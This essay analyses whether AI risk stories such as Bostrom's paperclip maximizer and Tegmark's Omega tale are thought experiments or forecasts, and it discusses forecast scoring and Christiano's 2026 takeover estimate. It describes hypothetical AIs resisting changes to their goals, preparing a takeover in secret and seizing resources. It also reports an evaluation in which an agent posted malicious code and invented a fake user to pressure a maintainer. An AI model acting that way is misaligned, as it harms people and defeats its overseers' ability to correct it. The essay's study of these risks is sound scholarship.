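# AI Risk Stories Read as Forecasts: The Paperclip Maximizer, the Omega Team and Similar Thought Experiments

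## Stories, scenarios and forecasts: what the dispute is about

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper on superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the thought experiment, well-meaning programmers build such a machine but make a big mistake in designing its goals, so that its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine resists every attempt to change this goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears no malice toward people, who die as a side effect because the factories use up what they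 need to live.

The Omega tale is the fictional prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. Nautilus also ran it as an excerpt, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A team inside a technology company, the Omegas, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus that excels at one task, programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning and are running its fifth version by two in the afternoon. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and make money from its work, first through small online jobs, then through animated films, inventions and news channels that viewers trust more than any others. Parties that back the Omegas' programme win elections in one country after another. Eventually an alliance of their companies takes over most of the work of governments, and a single power runs the planet.

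Some readers take these stories as teaching aids, and others as predictions that events can confirm or refute. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because people use "thought experiment", "scenario" and "prediction" interchangeably.

### Why the writers made cases up

In 2003 there was no superintelligence to study. Bostrom did not count Deep Blue, the chess computer, as one because it was smart only in one narrow domain, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. He thought the history of earlier inventions was a poor guide to superintelligence, partly because the step up from human-level AI might take days rather than years. He thought human psychology was a poor guide too, because an artificial mind need not have anything like human motives. That leaves a writer with little to work with except reasoning about imagined machines.

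Tegmark also argued that people learned to live with fire by making repeated mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, the fire alarm and the fire department, but that this method fails once a technology is so powerful that a single accident could outweigh all its benefits. Safety work then has to come before the accident, so somebody has to imagine the accident first. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. He replies that technology has mostly improved gradually, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems and then work to prevent variations on them. If Hanson is right, the shortage of real examples was a reason to wait for real problems to appear.

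By 2022 researchers had plenty of AI systems to examine, but the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt still defended thought experiments, in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), as one way to anticipate abilities that future systems might have and present ones lack. In *Anchor weights for ML* he treated them as one of several inputs to a forecast of future AI and gave each input a rough weight: 4 for current machine-learning systems, 3 for complex systems in general, 2 for thought experiments and 0.5 for evolution.

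### Four terms

A thought experiment is an imagined case that tests or supports a general claim, and the case need never happen for the claim to hold. Suppose a block of flats lets residents park wherever they find a space, and one of them objects that a man with six cars might move in. Nobody in the building owns six cars and perhaps nobody ever will, but the objection still shows that the rule doesn't limit how many spaces one resident can take.

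The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual steps as picturing a situation, letting it run, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. Its opening example comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, so space must be infinite. The argument fails because a space can be finite and still have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length and no end. Geometry was enough to show this, whether or not anyone could ever reach the edge with a spear. The entry also notes that few people object to thought experiments as illustrations or in teaching, and that the controversy begins when someone uses an imagined case to find out about the real world. Much of the dispute over AI stories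 is about that second use.

"Intuition pump" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuitive judgement. He coined the term to disparage John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules, and the reader is supposed to conclude that a computer understands nothing either. "They're not arguments, they're stories," Dennett says of intuition pumps in Brockman's *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (1996), though he adds that they are fine in the right hands, and he likes to make them himself. He later defined them as "little stories designed to provoke a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition", as quoted in Goldberg's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*. Parents often use them. When a girl grabs her brother's toy, her father asks how she would like it if her brother did that to her, and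 she sees the point even though he hasn't proved anything.

A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, with or without a probability attached. A family with a flight to catch might imagine that their train is late, they miss check-in and they spend the night at the airport. They don't expect this to happen, but they take an earlier train anyway. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and adds that it "is not a forecast".

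A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, and it must be definite enough to check later. An example is "There is a 70% chance of rain here tomorrow."

A scenario can become a forecast without any change to its description if its author adds, or lets readers assume, a judgement about how likely it is. By the IPCC's account, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The IPCC's definition also requires a scenario to be plausible. A thought experiment need not be, as with Lucretius's, which places a spearman at the edge of the universe. So a defender who calls the Omega tale a scenario, rather than a thought experiment, commits Tegmark to the further claim that it is plausible.

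### Can, would and will

The terms above distinguish kinds of story. It also helps to sort the claims people draw from those stories, and the example of a dog in a garden shows how.

"The dog can get over that fence" is a possibility claim, and it may still be true even if the dog stays in the yard for a month. "If you leave the gate open, the dog will get out" is a conditional claim, which can be tested only on days when someone leaves the gate open. "The dog will get out this week" is an unconditional claim, which can be checked at the end of the week.

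Thought experiments are most defensible when they support claims about what is possible. In the philosopher Roy Sorensen's classification, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one type refutes a theory by showing that something it rules out is possible. Rachel Cooper explains in her 2005 paper *Thought Experiments* how this could work. The thinker tries to build a consistent model of the imagined case, and the case is possible if and only if such a model can be built. Read this way, the paperclip maximizer is a counterexample to the belief that a truly intelligent machine must have sensible goals. A single coherent counterexample refutes that belief, even if nobody ever builds the machine.

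Climate scientists routinely make conditional claims. *Climate Projection*, by the satellite agencies' committee CEOS, defines a climate projection as a simulated response to a path of future emissions that rests on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". If the world cuts its emissions, a projection for high emissions is left untested rather than proved false.

A great many awful things are possible, and nobody can prepare for all of them. To get from "this could happen" to "we should do something about it", a writer needs to give at least some probability. Bostrom saw no good ground for giving a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then living, and he argued that with consequences so enormous even a small probability would deserve serious thought. A conditional claim can also become a forecast if the person making it believes the condition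 will be met. Someone who says that an open gate means a lost dog, and who also believes that somebody is bound to leave the gate open, has in effect predicted a lost dog. A critic who finds a forecast inside an AI story has usually combined a conditional claim from one place with a belief about the future from another. Whether that reading is fair depends on what the author wrote about the condition.

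### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

Scoring a claim means comparing it with what happened and marking it right, wrong or undecided by a rule fixed in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent years running forecasting tournaments, says in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015) that this requires a well-defined outcome and time frame, and an explicit probability.

People tend to leave out the probability. In *Superforecasting*, written with Tetlock, Gardner (2015) complains that a forecaster who says something "could" or "might" happen could be saying almost anything. Words that sound firmer are not much better. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop exercise in which participants had to turn the phrase "fair chance" into a number. An adviser had used the phrase in 1961 about the planned Bay of Pigs invasion. The participants' answers ran from 15% to 75%,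 with a median of 60%.

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast that states a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it does not happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. Events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, so one forecast is not enough to tell good judgement from luck.

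Neither story meets Tetlock's requirements. The paperclip maximizer has an outcome but no date or probability. Tegmark times events almost to the hour, but he counts from the launch of Prometheus and gives no date or likelihood for the launch. Nobody can show that either story failed as a forecast, but Tetlock would be slow to count that in its favour. He complains that famous pundits describe something vivid and easy to imagine but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so they appear to take a risk when they have taken none. He was not talking about AI, but a story that nobody can score may be an honest illustration or a prediction with the checkable parts missing, and it can be hard to tell which from the text.

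By contrast, Paul Christiano made a plain forecast when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. He had less need of invented stories than Bostrom had in 2003. His example was a real safety evaluation from earlier in 2026, in which an AI agent posted malicious code and then invented a fake user to put pressure on the person who maintained the software.

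The sentence has an event and a date, and although "high risk" is no more precise than "fair chance", Christiano went on to define the event and estimate its probability. In the longer quotation in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run things on Earth as humans do today, and in which anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers didn't take precautions that slowed them down. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking in a personal capacity,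 as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Even this forecast can be tested only loosely. The coin flip is conditional, so it will go untested if governments slow AI down. "More like 10% than 1%" is a range. If there is no takeover by November 2027, that will barely count against him, because a 10% forecast would score 0.01 and a 1% forecast 0.0001, both excellent. But he has said what he expects, by when and roughly how likely he thinks it is, so people can hold him to it.

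### Four readings of the stories

One view is that the stories are only illustrations. Much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place on the forum LessWrong, and its wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer* says paperclips were used "for illustrative purposes" because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir no feelings.

Others hold that readers misread the paperclip story and that it reflects a real prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, takes this position. He has since said that the story was about an AI that ends up with a goal nobody gave it.

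Critics read these stories as disguised forecasts and think they are bad ones. Hanson, for instance, treats the Omega story as what Tegmark thinks could well happen, and finds the reasons for it weak.

Admirers of the Omega tale take it as a forecast too, but believe that it is coming true.

Whether a story counts as a forecast affects its author's reputation. A failed forecast counts against the person who made it and against that person's next warning. But if Bostrom was only illustrating a point, he loses nothing if the world never fills up with paperclips. Likewise, if Tegmark's Omega story was never a forecast, he gets no credit for predicting the parts that happen and no blame for the parts that don't. It is tempting to wait and call a story a prediction if events seem to match it, or an illustration if they don't. The best check on that is what Bostrom and Tegmark wrote at the time.

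## Bostrom's paperclip maximizer as a claim about what is possible

Bostrom mentions paperclips in only two places in his 2003 paper, for a sentence or two each time. In one he writes that a paperclip maximizer "seems perfectly possible", and in the other that a design mistake "could result" in one. Both are claims about what is possible, and he never writes that anyone will build such a machine or is likely to.

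### The two mentions in 2003

The phrase "seems perfectly possible" comes from a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions. One is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and Bostrom gives two examples. People are rarely willing slaves, he writes, but there is nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular human, and which has no desire to free itself. It also seems perfectly possible to have one whose sole goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. Later retellings tend to leave out the willing servant. When both examples are included, the passage is barely a warning. Bostrom is telling readers not to assume that a machine will resent its orders or that it will share their idea of what is worth doing.

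The paperclip maximizer is a counterexample to the belief that clever machines must have sensible goals, so it only has to be coherent. There was no superintelligence to examine in 2003, so Bostrom needed an argument that his example was coherent. He did not give a full one until 2012.

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom returns to the paperclip example while discussing whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. One risk is that its makers fail to give it the highest goal of doing good to everyone. They might build it to serve only a small group, or well-meaning programmers might make a mistake about its goals that leads it to build paperclip factories. A subtler result of such a mistake could be a false utopia that might look desirable today but in which people have permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

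Bostrom puts so much weight on a machine's first goal because he thinks it will last. He argues by analogy with friendship. A friend who tries to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a real friend wants to go on caring about you. More generally, if an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that switching to Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to switch. Bostrom first uses this argument to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly. The same argument implies that a paperclip maximizer will keep its bad goal. He limits the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and notes that people may not have one. The claim that the maximizer would keep its goal therefore applies only to machines with this design. He did recommend the design, though, because it would keep a friendly machine friendly.

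Bostrom concludes the paper by saying that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He would be unlikely to have advised this if he expected superintelligence to turn the earth into paperclips. He thought that advanced nanotechnology might also threaten human survival, and that a superintelligence could help people deal with it. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive that danger and then face superintelligence as well.

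Bostrom also uses the phrase "a cartoonish sketch" in the paper, to apologise for how short it is. The apology covers everything in the paper, including his claims that a superintelligence would probably develop cures for ageing and weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. He meant those claims seriously, so the phrase can't show that he meant the paperclip example any less seriously.

### Any goal with any intelligence

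Bostrom made the fuller argument in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, where he named his claim about motives the orthogonality thesis. He repeated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes on a graph, where the position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reviewed Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), where he gives the example of someone as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. This would be very odd in a human being, but it involves no contradiction.

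The thesis depends on what Bostrom means by "intelligence", which is skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. A machine that outwitted everybody and covered the planet in paperclip factories would be intelligent in this sense. It would be just as dangerous if some readers declined to call it intelligent because it was doing something so stupid.

Bostrom also offers an explanation for why the idea is hard to accept. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian. They seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains are nearly identical in structure, and among all possible minds they would count as "virtual clones". If Bostrom is right, people have met only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and their sense of what a mind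 could want is a poor guide to the rest. But it doesn't follow that a strange mind is likely. Engineers don't pick minds at random, and a company would much rather sell a machine whose goals roughly match those of its customers.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that goals are separate from intelligence but draws the opposite conclusion from Bostrom. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him in her notes on the chapter about catastrophic failures, *Superintelligence 12* (2014). "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes. He asks why clever robots would want to depose their masters. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate.

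A paperclip maximizer has no such urge, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't need one, because agents with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher John Danaher, summarizing the argument on the site of the technology think tank IEET, completes it by adding that humans either consist of resources that a superintelligence could use or depend on such resources.

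The idea that the machine would kill people therefore needs more support than the idea that it could have the goal of making paperclips. Orthogonality only requires that such a goal be possible. The killing depends on instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what most capable agents would tend to do with most goals, and experience with real machines could count for or against it.

Readers mixed up these questions from the start. In the discussion under Grace's notes, one participant told the others to drop paperclip maximizers because they have little to do "with how minds will eventually be designed". The participant argued that people juggle many goals and settle for what is good enough, and that a sensible designer would build machines to do the same. Another replied that somebody who writes a mind from scratch could give it a single goal. Both may be right, since the first was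 talking about what engineers will do and the second about what they could do.

### The sparrows and the preface

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who, tired after days of nest-building, imagine how much easier life would be with an owl to help them. Pastus, an elder, proposes sending scouts to find an owl's egg or an abandoned owlet. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first think about how to tame owls. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds extremely difficult, so they should start by finding an egg. The flock flies off to search, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They find it very hard without an owl to practise on, and they fear that the others will return with an egg before they have worked out how to do it.

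Bostrom then writes that how the story ends "is not known", and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. No owl arrives and no sparrow gets eaten. The fable is about which of two jobs to do first, and Scronkfinkle's question would be a good one even if the owl turned out to be gentle. Scronkfinkle forecasts that "This will surely be our undoing", but Bostrom as narrator doesn't confirm it. Bostrom's publisher ran the fable on its blog as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014) and stopped before the last sentence, so people who read it there saw the fear but not the open ending.

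In the preface, Bostrom says he does not argue that a big breakthrough in AI is close, or that anyone can predict precisely when one might come. He thinks it "somewhat likely" that machines will surpass human brains in general intelligence sometime this century. He also says that many of the points in the book "are probably wrong", and that he may have missed considerations that would overturn some or all of his conclusions. He lists the qualifiers he uses throughout the text, from "possibly" and "might" to "very likely" and "almost certainly", and says he placed each one deliberately.

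Bostrom's admission that his book is likely to be seriously wrong gives less support than it seems to for reading the stories only as illustrations, because a writer can only be wrong about something he has asserted. A fable like the one about the sparrows needs no such admission. If Bostrom chose every qualifier with care, then he also meant each "probably" and "very likely", and readers can hold him to them. He also says he thinks the alternatives to his views are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.

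Unlike the paperclip story, Bostrom's remark about the board game Go, included in *Highlighted passages*, gives an event, a rough date and a condition. Go programs had been improving by about one dan, a grade of playing strength, each year, and he wrote that if this continued they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In 2016, two years after the book came out, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Progress had sped up, so strictly speaking Bostrom's condition failed and his claim went untested, but ten years was too long.

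### "Make us happy"

The book's chapter on doom covers what Bostrom calls malignant failure modes, ways an AI project can fail that end in existential catastrophe. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Danaher quotes the chapter's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future.

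Most software fails by not working, and software that doesn't work can't take over the world. Grace compares two ways a car's GPS can fail. If you wire it wrongly, it will probably just break, but if you type in the wrong address, it will guide you very competently to the wrong place. A malignant failure has to be like the wrong address, with nearly everything working superbly except the goal. Grace asks whether people who fail at building AI are likely to fail in this way, and the examples in the chapter can't show whether they are.

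One of the malignant failures is perverse instantiation, in which the AI meets the stated goal in a way that defeats what the programmers meant. Suppose they want people to be happy and tell the AI to make people smile. It could do so by interfering with their facial muscles. So the programmers name happiness itself as the goal instead. Bostrom thinks this would be very hard, because a definition of happiness in code must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. But he supposes that they somehow manage it, and the AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brains.

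Bostrom imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must understand that nobody meant this. He replies that the AI may indeed understand, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Critics still argue about this reply. Similarly, if parents pay their son a pound for every book he reads, he may read forty picture books in an afternoon, even though he knows that isn't what they had in mind.

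Bostrom says these examples "are only meant as illustrations". He means that an AI might find other ways to meet the goal more fully, and would prefer those, not that nothing of the kind will happen. Electrodes, for example, are rather inefficient. He writes that a "more plausible" way would be for the AI to copy people's minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of bliss and play it over and over on fast machines. This would produce far more pleasure than electrodes could, as long as the copies counted as "us".

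So Bostrom drops the electrodes but keeps the claim. How the AI makes people happy is an incidental detail, and he changes it himself within a paragraph. His conclusion depends on the premise that the goal the programmers write down will differ from the goal they have in mind, and that a powerful AI will act on the written one. Even if the examples are called illustrations, evidence can still count against that premise. A writer who wanted only to illustrate would also have had little reason to say which version was more plausible.

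### A factory and ten paperclips

Paperclips appear in the same chapter under infrastructure profusion, where an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at humanity's expense. This time the AI runs a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Microcosmographia's *Every Paragraph A Doomsday* (2015) calls the book "surreally hilarious" for treating absurd science-fiction scenarios so seriously.

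The factory changes the story a little. In 2003 the paperclip goal came from a big mistake in the design. In 2014 paperclips are a sensible thing for a factory to make, and the mistake is that nobody set a limit. (In LessWrong's later squiggle version, nobody chose the goal at all.)

Bostrom argues that asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not solve the problem. Grace summarises his case of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Suppose it scores 1 if there really are ten and 0 if there are not, and tries to maximise its expected score. After making ten and counting them, it is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, so its expected score is 0.999. Installing another camera and counting again might make it 99.99% sure, which would raise its expected score to 0.9999. The gain of 0.0009 is tiny, but stopping gains nothing, and nothing in its goal penalises adding cameras. Because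 it never reaches 100% certainty, the AI keeps checking, and then builds equipment to check the checking equipment.

The argument doesn't cover every goal. Grace mentions goals that have a short time horizon or take few resources to fulfil, either of which would make building vast infrastructure less worthwhile, and she suggests that risk-averse preferences may be another exception. Ordinary engineers would also tell the machine to count once and switch itself off. The ten-paperclip example does support the narrower claim that a modest-sounding goal can have no natural stopping point.

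An earlier chapter, on cognitive superpowers, comes closer to a story about the future. In it, Bostrom describes an AI takeover in four phases. People build a first AI, it becomes better than they are at improving its own design, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts in the open. Bostrom titles this part "An AI takeover scenario", and the "An" suggests that he saw it as one of several ways a takeover could happen. But if he meant "scenario" as climate scientists do, he was calling this course of events plausible, which is more than he needed to claim for the paperclips.

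### What he did assert

Apart from the paperclip example, Bostrom predicts in the 2003 paper that if superintelligence is feasible, "it will likely be developed sooner or later", so people will probably have to take the gamble one day whatever they decide now.

The eighth chapter of the 2014 book is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Bostrom leans towards yes. He argues that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, the rapid climb from modest machine intelligence to superintelligence, and that things "could easily" end with humanity quickly going extinct. Brundage reads him as making the stronger claim that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic. Bostrom's claim is conditional, because a default is what happens if people don't step in, and much of the rest of the book is about how they could step in.

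The philosopher Gregor Betz laid out the reasoning as an argument map in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). Three premises carry the claim about catastrophe:

- A superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control, including humans.
- Its abilities would not determine its final goals.
- Whatever its final goals were, it would probably seek as many physical resources as possible.

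A separate argument supports the view that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century, on the grounds that there are several technical routes to it and that intelligent systems can improve themselves further. Paperclips don't appear in the map, and Bostrom could have used another example. Elsewhere in the book he mentions an AI that cares only about discovering digits of pi. Showing that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer therefore doesn't weaken the argument. A critic could remove the first premise by showing that one AI project could never get that far ahead of everyone else, as Robin Hanson believes.

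Bostrom thinks superintelligence will likely come, and that catastrophe is plausible if it comes and nobody has learned to control it. These claims don't add up to a forecast of how likely catastrophe is, because he doesn't say how likely people are to learn in time. He says only, in the preface, that the problem "looks quite difficult" and that they will probably get only one chance. His claims therefore fit very different levels of risk. Suppose a reader takes "likely" to mean 80%, and puts the chance of catastrophe from an uncontrolled superintelligence at 50%. If nobody ever solves the control problem, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If there is a 90% chance that somebody solves it in time, and solving it removes the danger, the risk is 4%.

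Bostrom's summary of expert opinion, which Brundage quotes, is just as broad. He writes that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, though it may come considerably sooner or much later, and that extremely good outcomes and human extinction may both have a significant chance. This is too broad to score as a forecast, and Bostrom concluded from it only that the subject was worth a closer look.

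Bostrom drops his hedges most noticeably at the end of the book, where he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Each of the many children has a trigger, and the chance that all of them will have the sense to put it down seems to him "almost negligible". "Some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button," he writes. He says shortly afterwards that the explosion might still be many decades off. But "bound to" is a very firm forecast that somebody will build superintelligence, which is one of the conditions his conditional claims depend on. The sentence about the button is much easier to read as a prediction than either of his 2003 passages about paperclips.

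### What he has said since

When Martin Ford interviewed Bostrom for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he asked whether the paperclip story was a good way to explain the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Bostrom called it "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures", in which you ask a system to do one thing and it perhaps goes well at first before going wrong. This fits the 2014 book, where the paperclip AI is one example among several. The interview is also consistent with the original 2003 paper, though it came fifteen years later and is weaker evidence than the paper of what he meant at the time.

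Other people's versions are often blunter than his. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article that the Cambridge research centre CSER reposted, describes the machine collecting, buying and stealing paperclips, and sums up the story as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." In his introduction to a 2026 interview with Bostrom, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Steven Levy has the AI destroy humanity because people get in the way of paperclip production.

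In the interview, Bostrom called himself "a fretful optimist", excited about what AI could do for human life but still convinced that things could really go wrong. He said some doomers' arguments had irked him, including those in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said everyone is even more likely to die if nobody builds it, as people have for the last several hundred thousand years. He had recently posted a paper arguing that even a quite risky AI could raise life expectancy for people alive now. His 2003 paper describing the paperclip maximizer had also recommended building superintelligence.

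## Tegmark's Omega tale as a question to the reader

Bostrom described his paperclip machine in a sentence or two in 2003, while Tegmark (2017) gives the Omega team a whole prelude in *Life 3.0*, with clock times, prices and rates of return. This detail makes the tale look like a forecast. Some of the tale is coherent, some depends on assumptions that are easy to miss, and Tegmark criticizes much of it later in the book.

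### The first weekend

The Omegas work inside a company that earns its money from narrower kinds of AI. Their colleagues see them as likeable dreamers, and the Omegas encourage this because they are close to success and want to keep it secret. Their chief executive has warned them that governments might resort to kidnapping to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead anyway because they believe somebody less idealistic will build general AI if they don't.

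Prometheus is still much worse than people at many things, including social skills, but the Omegas have made it very good at programming AI systems. They accept the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument that a machine that outdid people at every mental task could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is a mental task. Those machines could design even better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

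When the Omegas launch Prometheus at nine on Friday morning, it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself as version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0 starts at two in the afternoon and far exceeds the Omegas' benchmarks. By nightfall they have put version 10.0 to work earning money.

The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks such as transcribing audio or describing web pages. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task on the site, and it writes a small program for each. The Omegas run these programs on computers they rent from Amazon, using accounts they have opened for thousands of people who don't exist. Each dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two. Customers pay after about eight hours and the Omegas reinvest the money, so it doubles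 every eight hours. They limit their earnings to about a million dollars a day, because earning more would attract attention.

Tegmark gives the Omegas a return of 9% an hour, which he says multiplies their money by eight each day. These figures are consistent, since 9% an hour compounds to 1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99 over eight hours, almost exactly a doubling, and to 1.09²⁴ ≈ 7.9 over a day. He doesn't say how much the Omegas start with, but to make about $1 million on Sunday, as they do in the story, they would need only about $18,000 on Friday night. That would grow to about $143,000 by Saturday night and $1.14 million by Sunday night.

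The Omegas also consider selling computer games. They think they could turn $1 million into $250 million in eight days, which is about eight doublings, or 3% an hour. Tegmark calls this "slightly worse" than Mechanical Turk, though more sustainable. His arithmetic is right, but "slightly" understates the difference, because money doubles in a day at 3% an hour and grows eightfold at Mechanical Turk's 9%.

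A security specialist on the team talks the Omegas out of making computer games. They don't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they keep it off the internet and run its Mechanical Turk programs inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, the box lets in one audio file, lets out one text file and then wipes its memory. A game can't run in a box like that because it needs full use of the player's computer, and Prometheus might hide something in the code. A film seems safer. On Sunday Prometheus learns to watch a two-hour film in about a minute. That night the Omegas watch the first film it has made, an animated comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*, and a few of them tear up at the end.

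### From cartoons to a world government

The Omegas' streaming site opens the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and takes in more than $100 million a day after three. At 49 cents each, $100 million is about 204 million episodes a day. Going from $10 million to $100 million in two months means doubling about every eighteen days, much slower than on the first weekend, when the Mechanical Turk money doubled every eight hours.

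The inventions take longer still, because people have to build them. Prometheus writes research reports, and the Omegas pass them to human scientists and engineers, who believe the reports come from colleagues at other sites. Within two years these teams are making better computer hardware than anyone has ever had, and the Omegas keep it for Prometheus. Firms that seem unconnected, but that the Omegas secretly control, release a rush of new products, including a battery that charges in under a minute and a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best competitor. Robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, shops, farming and several other industries, and the firms spend much of their profit hiring people, often those the robots replaced, for community projects.

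The Omegas start their news channels within a year of the launch. The channels are free, carry no advertisements and lose money on purpose. In divided countries, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side. After about two years, when viewers trust the channels, the Omegas begin to use them for persuasion. They also offer excellent online courses, some of which include a series of videos designed to change students' political views step by step.

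Support grows for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The programme's real purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. Omega-controlled companies form a Humanitarian Alliance, which provides better schools and services than governments do and eventually has a bigger budget than all of them combined. Tegmark explains that the companies could win over the poorest half of the world's people with a modest share of their profits, because that half had been earning only about 4% of the world's income. Doubling their income would therefore cost only about 4% of world income.

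Prometheus becomes superhuman over a weekend, but the Omegas take years to gain control of the world. They could go faster if they let Prometheus out of confinement, but they don't dare. The tale stops once they are in charge, and its last line is a question about what their plan was. Tegmark says later in the book, "I honestly don't know."

### The questions at the end and the missing footnote

After the tale, Tegmark addresses the reader directly. He says the rest of the book is about another tale, "one that's not yet written", of our own future with AI. He asks whether "something remotely like the Omega story" could occur and, if so, whether the reader would want it to.

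The second question, whether it would be bad if a company did what the Omegas do, does not depend on any forecast. A reader could be sure that no company ever will and still find the question hard to answer. Nobody wants to be turned into paperclips, but most people in the Omega tale are better off. Wars die down, services improve, and most voters tell pollsters that their lives are getting better. But these voters have unknowingly lost any real say in who governs them.

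Nautilus printed the tale under the line "How AI might take over the world". "Might" makes this a claim about possibility, but the line doesn't fit the plot very well, since the Omegas take over and Prometheus stays locked in its room. The magazine's closing note also differs from the book. It calls the rest of the book a tale "that's not fictional and not yet written", and the words "not fictional" are not in Tegmark's original passage. Those words refer to humanity's real future and imply that the Omega tale is fiction. A reader who half remembers the phrase could easily think it means the Omega tale is not fictional.

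Nautilus also dropped a footnote, leaving an asterisk with no note early in the tale, after a sentence about the data that Prometheus learns from. Penguin's online extract has the same gap. In the book, the footnote reads, "For simplicity, I've assumed today's economy and technology in this story", and adds that most researchers guess human-level general AI is at least decades away.

The tale is full of real companies and products from the time, such as Netflix and Mechanical Turk, which make it feel as though it could happen next month. Tegmark explains in a footnote that he used them for convenience, but people who read the tale only in Nautilus never saw that explanation.

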